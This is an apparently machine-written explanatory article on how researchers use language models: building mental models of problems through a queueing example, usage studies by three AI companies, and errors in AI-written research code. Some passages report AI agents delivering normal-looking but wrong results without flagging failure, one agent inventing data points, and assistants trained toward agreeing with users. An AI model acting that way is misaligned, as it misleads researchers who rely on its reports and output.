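# Language models in research work: help with code and literature, and limits in building an understanding of a problem

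## What is a working mental model of a problem, and which parts of research need one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text or code on request. Researchers use LLMs in every phase of a study. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, lists uses in developing research questions, literature reviews, coding, data analysis and writing, as well as uses within the method itself, such as labelling data or simulating people. Many users report that coding and literature search go much faster with an LLM, but that working out how the parts of a problem fit together takes about as long as before.

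A program trained only on text continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to an instruction with more text like it. To make a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, developers train the program further on instructions paired with good responses, then adjust it toward the responses that human raters prefer. Barolo notes that this adjustment also makes the assistant more likely to agree with the user, which is a poor trait in a critic. A chat assistant returns text, and the user decides what to do with it.

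A coding agent is an LLM that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human intervention. The LLM writes a structured request, for instance to run a script. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the output to the LLM's input, so the LLM can respond to an error message by trying again. In the survey behind Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81% of social scientists had tried a chatbot in their research and 20% had adopted an agent.

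Semantic search finds documents by meaning. The software converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. A search for "jobs piling up at a machine" can therefore find a paper that uses the word "queue" instead.

### What the holder of a model can do

A working mental model of a problem is an understanding of which quantities matter, how they affect each other and what happens if one of them changes. Other people can't observe this understanding directly, so it is easier to define by what a person who has it can do.

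Someone with a working mental model of a problem can predict the effect of a change. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) borrow a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks: a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. What-if questions can test this in practice, a method that *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) adopts from a benchmark by Barman and colleagues. Researchers now test LLMs this way too, for example with the 220 open-ended questions in *The Illusion of What If* (2026).

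Someone with a working mental model can also tell important details from unimportant ones. People who build computer simulations do this as part of their work, and Robinson (2025), in *Tutorial: Concepts of Conceptual Modeling*, splits the choice into scope (what to include) and level of detail (how finely to represent each included thing). Robinson considers trying to include everything known about the system a major failure in any simulation project, because the modeller has then not abstracted anything.

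Someone with a mental model notices a contradiction even when the claim that causes it is well written and comes with figures. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) count this as part of understanding, which they define by the ability to explain, predict and contest claims. A person with a model can also tell when a question is badly posed, either because it has no answer or because the answer depends on something the questioner left out.

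Explaining is not among these abilities, though most people would probably name it first. A good explanation is the easiest thing to repeat from someone else's text, while a what-if question with an unusual twist is much harder to answer that way. Calculating correctly doesn't prove that someone has a working mental model either. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, recall a long-standing criticism of quantum mechanics, that it gives physicists an effective way to calculate but no conceptual understanding.

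Conceptual modelling is the work of building, testing and revising such a model, or of writing one down. Robinson locates the model in the modeller's mind and treats the flow diagram and the code as representations of it. The earlier *Tutorial: Choosing What to Model* (Robinson, 2012) describes this work as, by general agreement, the most difficult, least understood and most important task in a simulation study. Software engineers use the term more narrowly, for drawing formal diagrams of the entities in a domain, the relationships between them and the constraints they obey, often as a step towards building a database. The two senses overlap, since whoever draws the diagram must decide what matters. But an examiner can mark a diagram against a worked solution, which doesn't exist for an open research problem.

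### An illustration: one server, ten jobs an hour

Take a single server (a machine, say, or a clerk) that handles 10 jobs an hour on average, one at a time, in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random moments, and the time each job needs is random too, with many short jobs and a few long ones. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives the mean time that a job spends in the system, waiting and service together:

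mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The mean time is half an hour at 8 arrivals an hour, one hour at 9, and two hours at 9.5. It quadruples while arrivals rise by less than a fifth.

A researcher studying such a system might ask an LLM to simulate the queue at 9 arrivals an hour. This takes a few dozen lines of code, and the researcher can check the result quickly because the average time over a long run should come out near one hour. The researcher might also ask whether a formula for the mean time already exists. Semantic search suits this request well because the researcher may never have met the name "M/M/1". Both requests have definite answers, and the researcher can check the formula against a few simulated values.

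Then the researcher asks what is driving the delays, and the answer is that delays grow with load. This is true but nearly useless, because it rules out almost nothing. It would also be true if the three mean times were 30, 31 and 32 minutes. The only remedies it suggests are running fewer jobs or using a faster server, which the researcher has surely thought of.

The conceptual step is to see that load is not the only thing that matters. Keep 9 arrivals an hour and the same average speed, but let every job take exactly six minutes. For constant service times, Williamson, in *Queueing Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives

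mean wait = service time × load / (2 × (1 − load))

where the load is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, here 0.9. The wait is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.2 = 0.45 hours. Adding 0.1 hours of service gives 0.55 hours in the system, against a full hour before. The server works no faster on average and turns no job away, and yet the wait has halved. To get the same improvement from speed alone, with service times still random, the server would have to handle about 10.8 jobs an hour.

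More variable service times also make the wait longer. The general formula multiplies the constant-time wait by 1 + C², where C is the standard deviation of the service times divided by their mean. C is 0 for constant times and 1 for the random times in the example. If C is 2, meaning the jobs vary more but take the same time on average, the wait is 2.25 hours. So the length of the queue depends on the variability of the service times even when the arrival and service rates are fixed, as other lecture slides from the University of Calgary state explicitly.

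The reason is that a server cannot save unused capacity for later. When a bunch of arrivals or one very long job builds up a backlog, the server has only its spare tenth of capacity to clear it. Constant service times remove one cause of backlogs, but arrivals are still random. If arrivals were evenly spaced too, no job would wait.

Someone who has grasped this can do the rest without much calculation:

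- Serving the newest job first changes who waits but leaves the mean alone, provided the server finishes each job it starts and doesn't choose by length. For the mean, the order is an unimportant detail.
- If a colleague reports a mean of 20 minutes at 9 random arrivals an hour, something is off. Constant service times are the best case for a server that takes jobs in order, and they give 33 minutes. Perhaps the arrivals were really appointments.
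- "What is the mean time at 11 arrivals an hour?" is a badly posed question. The formula returns minus one hour. The queue simply grows for as long as the arrivals keep coming, and Williamson accordingly requires a load below one.

The last case is the worst in practice, because a simulation will still return a plausible-looking number, which will depend mostly on how long the programmer ran the simulation.

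The queue example distinguishes kinds of request, but it isn't evidence about LLMs, since it is a textbook case and a current LLM can readily bring up variability. The hard version is a problem for which nobody has yet written down the factor that corresponds to variability in the queue.

### Which research tasks lean on a model

Many journals use a standard scheme called CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, to record who did what in a study. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* lists 14 roles and separates conceptualization (ideas and overarching aims) from software, formal analysis, validation and writing. Individual researchers tend to use fewer categories. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation, and *Four ways I use LLMs* (2025) repeats these four steps. Six everyday tasks are enough to show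 where research needs a working mental model.

| Task | Possible without a working mental model | Needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Finding papers, extracting stated results | Seeing which results conflict and which bear on the problem |
| Ideation | Listing candidate questions | Choosing one, discarding those that are badly posed |
| Data gathering | Following a fixed protocol, screening records | Deciding what to measure, recognising a measurement that cannot be right |
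| Coding and analysis | Implementing a method that someone has specified | Choosing the method and what it leaves out, interpreting the result |
| Writing | Grammar, format, polishing | Working out the argument |
| Checking | Running tests, reproducing figures | Judging whether the test fits the question |

The line between work that needs a mental model and work that doesn't runs within each task, and Heidari and Mohseni draw it there too. In a systematic review of a well-organised literature, they place the understanding mainly in the synthesis, so a machine can take over retrieval and screening with little loss. In ethnography, the relationship between researcher and participants is the method, and there is no comparable part to hand over. They would delegate most when checking that results reproduce, provided the researchers already understand the work being checked. They would let an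 AI fix a mislabelled axis, but if an error changes a result, the researchers have to understand what went wrong or they can no longer defend the claim. This is mostly an argument about what the tasks consist of, though they cite experiments for parts of it, and other people could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

The mathematician Terence Tao divides work between himself and AI in much the same way. According to OpenAI, he uses AI to search the literature, write code, make plots, run calculations and test whether an approach is worth pursuing. He still does the core of the mathematics with pen and paper, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

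The table's two columns are less separate than they look. Robinson tells the story of a modeller stuck in a slow line at a self-service restaurant, who notices inefficient working and too few pay points and forms a model on the spot. The flow diagram, data and simulation come later. The modeller shows the unfinished simulation to the owner three times, and each time they find something in the model to change, so writing and running the code is one way the model improves. A researcher who delegates all the coding saves time but may lose these chances to improve the model, depending on how closely they look at what comes back.

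### Two complaints that sound alike

People who say that LLMs are weak on the conceptual side of research may mean that the LLM has no usable model of the subject, so its answers about a changed situation are recited or wrong. They may instead mean that the LLM does little to build the researcher's own model, whatever it can do itself. People express both complaints as "it didn't help me understand the problem", but either can be true without the other.

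Krenn and colleagues give a good example of a program that helped people understand something without understanding anything itself. High-throughput computations on ammonia under high pressure revealed an unexpected stable structure, with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where the researchers expected dense NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionization, a common process in acid-base chemistry, and scientists can now apply the principle to matter at high pressure without running a simulation. Krenn and colleagues call a computer in this role a muse and distinguish it from a computer that is itself an "agent of understanding". They had found no example of the latter by 2022, but that is weak evidence about the LLMs of 2026.

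The reverse case is an oracle, such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins. The same paper treats it as a black box whose predictions do not directly give biochemists any new understanding. An LLM with an excellent grasp of a subject could leave its user in the same position if it only gave finished answers. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish "verified" from "understood" findings, and they point out that a mathematician may check a proof line by line and learn that the theorem holds without learning why.

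The two complaints therefore need different evidence. To find out whether an LLM has a usable model, one has to question it and choose the questions carefully. Mitchell and Krakauer report that BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of natural-language arguments by exploiting spurious correlations in the data, and they conclude that tests suitable for people may not be suitable for machines. If an LLM answers one hour for the queue at 9 arrivals, that is very weak evidence of a usable model, since the formula is standard in textbooks. Correctly explaining what happens when the server slows down as the line gets longer would be stronger evidence.

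The direct way to find out whether an LLM has helped a researcher build a mental model is to test the researcher without the LLM. In the queue example, we could return a week later to the researcher who got the figure of 0.55 hours from an LLM and ask what happens to the wait if the average job still takes six minutes but a few jobs now take an hour. First-hand reports are weaker evidence, but they do address the researcher's understanding. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026), for instance, judges that some interaction with LLMs became a net gain for understanding mathematics in 2026, though the gain is still relatively small. This judgement leaves open how good the LLM is at mathematics.

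## Which research tasks do scientists give to language models?

The companies that run LLM assistants hold records of what people typed, so they are better placed than any one mathematician to find out what most scientists use LLMs for. In autumn 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study that combined such records with a survey of scientists. The studies show that scientists use LLMs mainly for data analysis, coding, reading and writing. They give a less clear picture of ideation, which means proposing and refining research questions, hypotheses and approaches. Ideation made up only about one in thirty of the research sessions that Anthropic counted, but OpenAI found that more than two thirds of the scientists it studied had used ChatGPT for it.

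### Three companies' records

Google published first, in September. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, began with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's LLM. Most Gemini users are not doing science, so a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) first discarded interactions about private life or education. A filter then kept only the occupations that do most of the research. Because these occupations also include many non-scientists, another classifier picked out the scientific work within them, which left a sample smaller than the original 15 million.

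The same team surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom use some form of AI every day, and catalogued over 2,600 specialised AI models like AlphaFold. The scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. They use LLMs for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. They use specialised models for predictions, data generation and classification in their own domain, which a count of chat sessions does not include.

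Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (5 November 2026), by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and six others, covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. People used the ordinary Claude apps for 128,914 of them and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the other 78,135. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean account of the study, notes that the sample includes only sessions from individual plans and, for Claude Code, only those in which a person worked with the agent directly. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, most of them active AI users in the life and health sciences, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

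*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT, then surveyed 251 of them. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary by 智东西, notes that some of the messages were sent to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI counted messages, while Anthropic counted sessions, each of which can contain dozens of messages.

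### How a model labels a session that nobody reads

A research session may contain unpublished data or a hypothesis that the scientist hasn't mentioned to anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore used software to sort the sessions and worked only with the labels. OpenAI's researchers did not read the messages or ChatGPT's replies.

박 describes how Anthropic sorted sessions by research task. An LLM classifies each session transcript as scientific research or not. A second classifier then assigns each research session to one field, one subfield and one task from SciNet, a fixed catalogue of research work that Althoff compiled with Cristian Alamos. They used an LLM to write the catalogue and modelled it on the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. SciNet has 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks, with an estimate of the hours researchers spend on each task per year. The team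 keeps labels such as "chemistry" or "data cleaning" and reports a total only when enough different accounts contribute to it.

To estimate how often the labels are wrong without reading real sessions, Anthropic produced 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels and ran the classifier on them. It got the field right in 83% of cases, the subfield in 74% and the task in 69%. Half of the transcripts still contained the wording of the correct label, which makes classification easier. On the other half, accuracy on tasks was 64%. Real sessions may well be harder to classify than artificial ones, since people drift from one thing to another.

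Many of these errors have little effect on the totals. A data-cleaning session labeled as another analysis task still counts as data analysis. Anthropic also repeated its calculations with only the 60–62% of sessions whose labels the classifier was most confident about, and the main correlations moved by no more than 0.04. This is good evidence that the broad pattern is real, but weaker evidence for small categories such as ideation, where a few thousand mislabeled sessions can change the total a lot.

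Critics have similarly objected that OpenAI's labeling method protects the scientists' privacy but leaves no way for a person to verify the labels, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by *Nature*.

### Use compared with research time

A third of sessions concern data analysis, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of research is data analysis. Anthropic therefore compared each task's share of sessions with its share of researchers' time, using SciNet's estimates. The comparison excludes teaching, peer review and other duties outside research, which take up an estimated 63.4% of researchers' working time.

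| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions | Claude use relative to time | Claude Code use relative to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ideation and hypothesis generation | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

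The last two columns show the share of sessions divided by the share of time. A value of 1 means that scientists use Claude for a type of work in proportion to the time it takes. By this measure, scientists use Claude Code nearly six times as heavily for data analysis as for ideation (1.7 versus 0.3).

The comparison is rough because it compares sessions with hours. A two-minute question and an afternoon's work with a coding agent each count as one session. The hours are also estimates. Ideation's 7.1% of research time is about 2.6% of all working time, or one hour in a 40-hour week, and this figure probably misses some of the thinking that scientists do outside working hours, such as on the walk home.

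Drafting manuscripts was the most common single task in both products, accounting for 18.6% of Claude sessions and 11.1% of Claude Code sessions. This is surprising because only a third of AI users in Anthropic's early 2026 survey of social scientists had ever used it to draft prose, while 97% of those with a coding agent and 77% of the rest had used it to write analysis code. Social scientists may be more reluctant than others to let an LLM write for them. Some sessions labeled as drafting may also have involved editing existing text, which the survey listed as a separate and more common use.

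According to Anthropic, how much scientists use Claude for a task depends on how well AI can do it. Its economists had an LLM rate how well AI could in theory do each task. Tasks in the top fifth of the ratings appeared in Claude at about twice their share of research time, and in Claude Code at four times. Tasks in the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, hardly appeared. As Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarizes the result, scientists use Claude most where AI already performs well, and less on the tasks they consider most important for discovery.

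The economists also scored how well each task suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding, and found that this helps to explain which tasks AI does well. The method needs a way to score success, which is easy when someone can test an answer quickly and reliably, for instance by running code. Choosing a research question is open-ended, and there is no quick way to test whether the choice was good. This at least partly explains why LLMs help more with code than with ideas. But the ratings of AI's ability at each task came from an LLM, which could overrate the tasks that its training covered well.

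Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers, but computer science accounts for 32.7% of Claude Code sessions. Chemists, who work in laboratories, and medical researchers, who spend much of their time with patients, make up a smaller share of Claude use than of the world's researchers.

### Why so few sessions are about ideas

The 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked ideation first in importance for research results and data gathering second. In the table, these two tasks have the least language model use relative to the time scientists spend on them. For data gathering, the main reason is that much of the work is physical. Online data collection, which needs no laboratory, can account for a larger share of model use than of scientists' time.

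Anthropic suggests that some ideation may happen in sessions labeled as another task. The researcher with the queue, for instance, might ask for both the simulation and the cause of the delays in one session. The classifier assigns each session a single task, and most of that transcript would be code. Ideation accounts for about 7,000 of the 207,049 sessions and would need about 14,700 to match its share of research time. The missing 7,600 or so are less than 4% of the sessions with other labels. But the classifier also makes the opposite error, and some of the 7,000 sessions are surely not about ideas.

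Anthropic also suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with ideas themselves, and that others consider current AI limited at it. Neither group would have sessions for generating ideas, so counting sessions can't distinguish scientists who gave up on an LLM because its suggestions were bland from those who never wanted its help. Evidence on how good LLMs are at coming up with ideas has to come from elsewhere.

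Ideation may also have a low ratio because it needs few exchanges for the time it takes. A researcher can spend a whole day thinking over one reply, which adds a day to the research time but only one session to the count. If so, we should expect a ratio below 1 even from scientists who find LLMs very useful for ideas.

The tasks also vary by product. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a specialised version that entered beta at the end of June, ideation made up 8% of sessions. That is slightly more than its share of research time and nearly four times its share in Claude Code, where scientists mostly want code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that in biology and biomedicine, the AI showed a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of Claude Science sessions, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude, so people also seem to hand over larger pieces of work there. The figures don't show whether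 the product encourages ideation or attracts scientists who already wanted it.

### How 68% of scientists fits with 4% of sessions

OpenAI found that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. This figure looks very different from Anthropic's, but the two are compatible because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted sessions. OpenAI included a scientist in the 68% if they sent at least three messages about ideas during the study period. The 1,819 scientists sent over 580,000 messages, an average of about 320 each, so three messages are roughly 1% of an average scientist's use.

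Most scientists have asked an LLM for help with an idea, but few do it often, so ideation can involve a large share of scientists and still be a tiny share of use. Suppose that 100 scientists send 320 messages each, and that 68 of them send ten messages each about ideas while the rest send none. Then 68% of the scientists have used the LLM for ideation, but ideation makes up only 680 of 32,000 messages, or 2%. Apart from the 320 and the 68%, these numbers are invented.

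OpenAI's totals also give less weight to heavy users. Liao and colleagues work out each scientist's mix of messages and then average over scientists, so someone who sends thousands of messages counts as much as someone who sends fifty. On this basis, reading and learning come first with 28%, and writing and communication second with 27%. Anthropic reports shares of all sessions, so frequent users count for more. If frequent users are mostly people who analyse data all day, this alone would raise the share of data analysis in Anthropic's figures.

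What scientists ask for when they bring up ideas is more informative than how many do it. According to 智东西, the messages about ideas divide as follows:

- In about 36%, the scientist already has an idea and asks ChatGPT to improve it.
- In about 35%, the scientist supplies a specific question and asks ChatGPT to help with it.
- In about 23%, the scientist asks ChatGPT to propose research questions.
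- The remaining 6% or so fit none of these.

Scientists bring their own question or idea about three times as often as they ask the AI for one. In the queue example, a scientist with an idea might write, "I think uneven job lengths cause the delays. What would count against that?", while one without an idea might ask, "What could I study about queues?" Scientists who are still looking for a direction often ask the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they are developing a specific question, they typically supply the question or idea and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it.

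A scientist who asks for objections to a hypothesis must already have some working mental model of the problem, which bears on the complaint that LLMs do little for a researcher's understanding. But message counts could mislead, because one proposed question may determine a year of work if the scientist takes it up, while forty requests for refinement may change a few sentences. According to 许, Liao says it is an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers and what effect they have there. The research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik worries that scientists who use AI for ideas will converge on the same popular topics.

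### How much time scientists think they save

Scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that they work about 1.9 times as fast with AI, for work of the same quality. They reported the largest gain for coding, which they thought would take nearly three times as long without AI. They thought ideation would take about twice as long, which seems to conflict with the view that LLMs are no use for ideas. But the ideation estimate is also the hardest for respondents to check, because they can't know how long an idea would have taken without AI. About 45% of respondents said they spent time checking or correcting the AI's answers, which reduced its value to them.

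In Google's survey, scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. The two estimates are surprisingly close. If researchers spend 36.6% of their time on research, as SciNet implies, they do 14.6 hours of it in a 40-hour week. At 1.9 times the speed, that work would take 7.7 hours, saving 6.9. I would not read much into this, since the surveys asked different people and both rely on the same kind of self-estimate.

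According to 许, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts that such figures are valid at all, arguing that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse.

In March 2026 Anthropic recruited quantitative social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that over the following six months the 400 started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but did not submit or post more papers.

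Anthropic's survey from the same spring had found a much larger difference. Researchers who had chosen to use coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than non-users in the same discipline and career stage. Much of that gap probably reflects the kind of researcher who adopts early, because it didn't appear when the tool was assigned at random.

The trial could still understate the benefit. Six months is short for a paper in the social sciences. The control group was also free to use AI, and 35% of it used AI for analysis, against 42% of the group with Claude Code. For robustness checks (repeating an analysis under different assumptions), the figures were 28% and 39%. The trial therefore compares somewhat heavier AI use with somewhat lighter use. Its result is also compatible with some scientists' feeling that their coding goes three times as fast, since a project can start sooner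 while its other steps take as long as before. Codreanu and colleagues found signs of this in their survey, where scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Anthropic's economists have also modelled how much AI could increase scientific output. In their scenarios, wide adoption of AI with current abilities multiplies output by 1.96 in computer science and 1.41 in chemistry. The scenarios don't fully account for the quality of the hypotheses that scientists would test.

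### Who is in the samples

All three companies studied users of their own products, and their own staff did much of the work. Liao is a paid contractor of OpenAI, and both co-authors work there. The samples also lean towards people who like AI. The scientists in OpenAI's study had signed up for a free AI programme, which probably helps explain why 98% of those surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Anthropic acknowledged that respondents to its spring survey were probably heavier users and more optimistic than the people who ignored the invitation.

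Volunteers of this kind probably inflate the estimates of time saved and the share of people who have tried an LLM for ideas. Their effect on the balance between tasks is less clear. Whether scientists appear to use LLMs more for writing or for analysis depends on which company's product is studied. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI report, from January, in which writing and communication was the most common use of ChatGPT among scientists and engineers, and analysis and calculation the least common. In Anthropic's sessions, data analysis is the most common use.

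The results least favorable to the companies deserve the most trust, because the companies had no commercial reason to exaggerate them. These include Anthropic's low count for ideation, the absence of extra papers in its trial, and the time that OpenAI's scientists spend on corrections.

Use is also changing so quickly that any of these figures could soon be out of date. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled to 40% between March and October 2026. Published papers are a poor guide to this change. Most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann, quoted by 许, says few authors declare it.

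Outside researchers can seldom check the companies' counts. Anthropic has written that the analyses companies publish often answer the companies' own questions, and in spring 2026 it let three external institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data through its privacy-preserving tool. The research institute Ai2 went further. With its paper *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026), it released 258,935 queries that researchers had made to its research assistant, Asta, and anyone can reanalyse them. These queries were about seven times as long as those in traditional search. But people use Asta largely to find and summarise papers, so its records can't show how scientists divide their requests between literature, code and ideas.

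## How much do language models help with research code?

LLMs now save many researchers time on code, though probably less than they believe, and much of the saving disappears before a study is finished. The main risk is a script that runs without an error message but computes something other than what the researcher wanted.

### What researchers hand over

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 written accounts by researchers who program, nearly all in the United States. Each researcher described one recent task, how they used an AI tool for it and how they decided the result was acceptable. Five kinds of task made up about three quarters of the accounts that named a task.

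| Task | Accounts | A typical request | Accounts where running the code was the only check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | 121 | Join two tables from separate files | 26 |
| Plotting | 100 | Give each bar in a chart its own colour | not reported |
| Debugging | 88 | Explain why a regression stops with an error | 31 |
| Mathematical and scientific computing | 59 | Solve a system of nonlinear equations | 7 |
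| Statistical analysis | 55 | Explore a table of gene activity | 7 |

Most of these people seem to have known which operation they wanted but not how to write it in the language they were using. One respondent could have written the program in SAS, a statistics package, but needed it in R because nobody else in the group used SAS. Others wanted the exact command for thickening a line in a plot, which they would otherwise have had to look up. Fewer let the AI choose the method too. One described some patterns in a dataset, asked how to detect them, and got a clustering method and a way to pick the number of clusters.

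The accounts date from summer 2025, when most respondents used ChatGPT and only seven named Claude Code as their main tool. Coding agents have since spread unevenly. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey of 1,260 social scientists, 20% used one every week, but the share was 39% among economists, 6% in public health and 4% in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, more than twice the share of tenured professors.

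### One analysis, step by step

Suppose a researcher is studying delays at two machines in a workshop and has two files for one day. The first lists every job's number, machine and arrival time. The second lists job numbers with the time work began on each. The researcher asks a coding agent to compare the average wait at the two machines and draw a chart.

1. The agent opens both files and prints the first few rows, which puts the column names into the LLM's input.
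2. The LLM writes a short script that matches the two tables by job number, subtracts each arrival time from the start time, averages the waits for each machine and draws two bars.
3. The agent runs the script, which stops with an error. One file stores the job numbers as text and the other stores them as numbers, and the software can't match the two.
4. The error message goes into the LLM's input. The LLM adds a line that converts the text to numbers, and the second run reaches the end.
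5. The agent inspects the output, enlarges the labels on the chart, saves it and reports that the average wait is 20 minutes at both machines.

In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, Pepinsky (2026) describes what Claude Code does when someone asks how education relates to political participation. It loads and cleans the data, runs regressions, draws figures and saves everything. If the user doesn't say which regression to run, the agent picks one, usually a suitable one in Pepinsky's experience. With a chatbot, the researcher would have to copy the script out and paste any error message back in.

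The answer in the workshop example is wrong. Twelve jobs arrived that day, six at each machine. At machine A they waited 10, 10, 20, 20, 30 and 30 minutes. At machine B four jobs waited 10, 20, 20 and 30 minutes, and then one very long job blocked the machine for the rest of the afternoon. When the log ended, the other two jobs had been waiting for 90 and 150 minutes.

A job enters the second file only when work on it begins, so those two jobs are missing from it. The script matched the tables with an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in the other table. An inner join is the default in pandas, the usual Python library for such work. The script therefore dropped the two longest waits of the day. If we count them at the values they had already reached, the average wait at machine B is 53 minutes, and the true average is higher.

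The only trace of the error is that the input has twelve jobs and the output has ten. A left join would keep all twelve and leave the missing start times blank, but pandas skips blanks when it takes an average, so the result would still be 20 minutes. Somebody has to know that a blank start time means the job is still waiting, and then decide how to treat a wait that is at least 90 minutes and may be much longer. An agent could well notice the missing rows, particularly if the researcher tells it to count them, but the files may not show whether the blanks are jobs still waiting or gaps in the record.

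### Why running the code misses such errors

A computer stops when a script contains an instruction it can't carry out, such as opening a file that doesn't exist or reading a column whose name is misspelled. It has no description of the researcher's question, so a script that answers a different question can still run without errors.

Letting an agent run and correct its own code helps a lot at first, but the gains soon shrink. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) tested LLMs that write solvers for quantum problems. Repeated runs and corrections raised the success rate significantly, but most of the gain came within the first five rounds. The corrections mainly removed syntax errors and errors in fitting the pieces of code together. For the more capable models, getting the science right became harder than getting the code to run.

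In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined the failures of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that checks its own plans. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 test tasks, and in 405 of those it delivered a normal-looking result without reporting any problem. In one task, it had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every row of one with every row of the other and returned a 25-row table. In another, an inner join silently dropped a whole year of data.

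The same team then built an agent called RADAR, whose software checks each operation against what it has already recorded about the data. It won't combine two tables without a rule for pairing the rows, and it rejects a filter for "United States" if a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada". Silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Among the answers that the agents delivered, mistakes in transforming the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. The checks did much less to prevent mistakes about which data belonged in the analysis, which fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%.

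These tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so researchers who use those models will probably see lower error rates. The kind of error that remains may matter more than the rate. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorts wrong analyses by the first thing that went wrong. Stronger models misunderstood the task or picked the wrong variable less often. Some of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose the wrong method less often, but they more often ran the intended operation and then misdescribed how the variables were related. In the first section's terms, they failed to see how the parts of a problem act on each other.

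A small unnoticed error can reverse a finding. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, gave agents 20 tasks in preparing data from a British study that has followed the same people since they were 14. Experienced researchers had already prepared the same data by hand, so the results could be compared cell by cell. The test used eight LLMs small enough to run on a researcher's own computer, because rules often forbid sending such data to an outside company. The best, Gemma 4 31B, got 86% of the 102 variables right, and six simple regressions on its data gave exactly the same coefficients as on the researchers' data.

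Ministral 3 14B, a weaker model, coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. The script ran without a warning, and the table looked fine. In the researchers' data, people who had been in paid work at 19 had incomes at 32 about £39 lower than the others. In Ministral's data, their incomes were about £11 higher, with a margin of error that included zero, so a regression of income on early employment would have shown no clear relationship.

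Nixon and colleagues had also explained in the instructions how to derive each variable, so people had already done much of the conceptual work. When the instructions only named the variables and their categories, 63% of the variables the best model produced were correct. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the coding of missing values, which is also where the workshop analysis went wrong.

People make coding errors too. Nixon and colleagues cite a study that found them in a quarter of the papers it examined from leading economics and political science journals. An imperfect agent could still do better, but its errors can be harder to spot. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), an agent that had to read measurements off a published figure left out some data points and made up others. A research assistant might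 also skip points, but would be unlikely to invent them.

### How researchers check the code

The researcher ran the code in 53% of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues could classify. The next most common checks were inspecting the output (23%), reading the code (19%) and looking at a plot (16%). Only 3% mentioned automated tests, which are small programs that compare the code's results with known answers, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

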